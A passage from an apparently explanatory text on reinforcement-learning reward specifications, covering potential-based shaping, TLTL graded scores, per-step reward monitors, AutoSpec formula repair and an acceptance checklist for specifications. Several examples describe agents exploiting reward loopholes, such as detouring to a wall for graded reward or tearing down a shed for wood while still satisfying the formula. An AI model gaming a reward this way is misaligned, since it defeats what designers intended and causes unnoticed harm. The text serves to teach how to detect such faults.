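The agent that steps on a decoration receives its 0.9 immediately and nothing afterwards, while the wandering agent collects the same amount in small pieces. Shaping doesn't change the best policy. It also doesn't change the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, provided that the runs are endless and their starting states come from the same distribution.

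Short training runs can change which behavior looks best. If a run stops after five steps and the designer ignores the remaining potential, the wandering agent has collected only 0.37, so stepping on a decoration looks better than exploring. To prevent this, the designer can set the potential to 0 at the end of every run. People should review the original rewards, and evaluation should use them too.

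Camacho and colleagues tested this shaping in 2019, with 30 training runs per method in each environment. It helped in the two grid worlds, which were the office, with four tasks, and the Minecraft-like game, with ten. It made no difference in WaterWorld, where the agent has to touch coloured balls moving around a box. WaterWorld was the only environment where the agent used a neural network, and the researchers had no explanation for the result.

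One limitation is that the potentials in the table depend only on the machine state, so an agent carrying coffee receives the same 0.1 whether it walks towards the office or away from it.

### Partial credit for a formula

Graded satisfaction rewards progress within a stage by measuring how close a run comes to satisfying a formula. TLTL, a logic for robots by Li and colleagues, scores runs much as SPECTRL does. A condition such as "the distance is below 0.2" scores 0.2 minus the distance. "And" and "always" take the lowest of the scores they combine, while "or" and "eventually" take the highest. For example, if $s$ is 11 and then 5, the condition $s < 10$ scores −1 and then 5, so the run scores 5 on "eventually $s < 10$". A positive score guarantees that the run satisfies the formula.

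The researchers tested the TLTL score on a simulated arm with three joints. When the arm had to reach one goal and avoid obstacles, a carefully tuned distance-based reward did about as well as the TLTL score. When it had to visit three goals in order, the TLTL score did much better. They measured success by the TLTL score itself, which favours agents trained on it, but TLTL also did better in a test on a real robot. The robot trained with TLTL learned to put bread in a toaster and succeeded in all ten trials, while a robot trained with a handwritten reward never learned when to open its gripper.

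The paper's printed score for the toaster task contains a mistake that testing it on a hand-written history of a bad run would catch. The robot must touch neither the table nor the toaster, so the score for this rule should be the lower of the two clauses' scores, but the printed formula takes the higher. If the gripper is 1 centimetre inside the table's region and 20 centimetres from the toaster, the clauses score −1 and 20, so the formula returns 20 and the run passes. This may be only a misprint, since the researchers generated their scores automatically.

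TLTL gives its reward only at the end of a run, while the monitors in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* give one after every step. Each proposition has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and the monitor stores the highest and lowest values so far. For a pole balanced on a cart, *balanced* is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians. If the angle is 0.02, 0.10 and then 0.05 over three steps, *balanced* is 0.90, 0.52 and 0.76. "Always *balanced*" takes the lowest value so far, so it is 0.90, 0.52 and 0.52. An ordinary true-or-false monitor would give 1 each time. The policy needs the stored values too, because they affect future rewards, but the paper's formal definition of the agent's state omits them.

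The researchers compared graded monitors, true-or-false monitors and the rewards supplied with 12 environments. The table shows average task completion during training for six of these environments.

| Environment | Supplied reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | 99% | 5% | 95% |
| Pendulum (swing up and balance) | 74% | 45% | 72% |
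| Mountain Car (drive out of a valley) | 40% | 37% | 42% |
| Frozen Lake (cross a grid with holes) | 59% | 62% | 59% |
| Taxi (collect and drop off passengers) | 71% | 47% | 53% |
| Conveyor Belt (a safety test on a grid) | 61% | 27% | 29% |

Graded monitors beat true-or-false ones in 11 of the 12 environments, often narrowly. The exception, Frozen Lake, contradicts the paper's claim that graded monitors consistently do at least as well. The supplied reward was best in nine environments. For the pole, the measure of task completion averages the same two quantities that the graded monitor rewards, which probably helps the monitor.

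Unlike potential-based shaping, graded satisfaction can change the best policy. Suppose an office lies behind a wall, and on every step the monitor gives a reward equal to the agent's greatest closeness to the office so far. The direct route round the wall reaches the office on step 5, and closeness stays at 0.5 until then. The agent earns more by walking up to the wall first, where closeness is 0.9 from step 2, even though it then reaches the office only on step 8.

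| Reward, with a discount factor of 0.9 | Direct route | By way of the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on every step from arrival | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| greatest closeness so far | 8.3 | 9.1 |

With the graded reward, the agent does better by standing at the wall first. The researchers noticed a similar problem in their grid worlds, where distances that ignored obstacles led agents to the wrong places.

### Repairing specifications that are too coarse

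Sometimes a formula is correct but gives so little guidance that the agent can't learn from it. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that rewrites such formulas in SPECTRL, the language built from "achieve", "ensuring", sequence and "or". AutoSpec represents the specification as a graph in which each point is a region to reach and each arrow is a stage with its own policy. If a stage succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec analyzes the runs collected so far and tries repairs in a fixed order until one works. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma tested the repairs on grids of nine rooms.

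| Fault | Repair | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is a trap | keep only the part that successful runs reached | 15% | 85% |
| The short route has a dangerous gap | avoid the places where runs failed | 30% | 75% |
| The stage is too long | add a waypoint halfway along successful runs | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting points lead nowhere | keep only the side where runs succeeded | 40% | 80% |

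If none of these works, AutoSpec looks for a way through another region in the graph. On randomly generated grids of 100 rooms, the repairs raised the success rate for the whole task from about 20% to 60%, while computing time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. (The gain from dropping bad starting points partly reflects an easier task, unless an earlier stage can bring the agent to the good ones.)

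Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run satisfying a specification repaired by AutoSpec also satisfies the original. They cannot guarantee that AutoSpec will find a repair, and it found none when the underlying learning algorithm spread its training too thinly to produce any successful runs on the later stages.

The guarantee applies to the original formula, including its mistakes. AutoSpec learns from runs that count as successes under that formula. If a specification for E1 counts wasted wood as success, and wasting the wood is easier than building the bridge, a repair could steer the agent towards runs without a bridge. The repaired version may also exclude good runs that the agent hadn't tried yet. It therefore needs the same checks as the original.

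### An acceptance procedure

A designer can go through the checks in order of cost and return to the specification whenever one fails.

| Check | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Run the specification on hand-made histories | wrong operators, repeated rewards, off-by-one steps |
| Search for the cheapest run that earns the reward | rewards for doing nothing, loopholes |
| Compare rankings with a person's, including gambles | wrong weights, penalties that are too small |
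| Compare the best policies with and without added rewards in a small environment | partial credit that changes the task |
| Train, then count how many runs satisfy each formula | harmful discounting, failure to learn |
| Let people watch runs without seeing the scores | missing requirements, wrong labels |

Checking that a trained policy follows a rule takes many runs. A policy that breaks the rule in 10% of runs has about a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without a violation ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$), so passing 20 runs is weak evidence that it follows the rule. A policy that breaks it in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation.

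Repeating the training with another algorithm helps to locate a fault. If one agent satisfies the formulas and another doesn't, the specification is learnable, and the designer should look at the algorithm that failed. If both earn a high return and break the same rule, the cause is more likely to be the weights or the discount factor.

A check that uses only the formula assumes the labels are correct, so it won't catch a detector that labels a shadow as a bridge. It also can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. The agent that tears down the shed for wood can satisfy E1 in every run, match the person's ranking of runs in which the shed was never at risk, and train without trouble, so somebody has to notice that the shed is gone and object.
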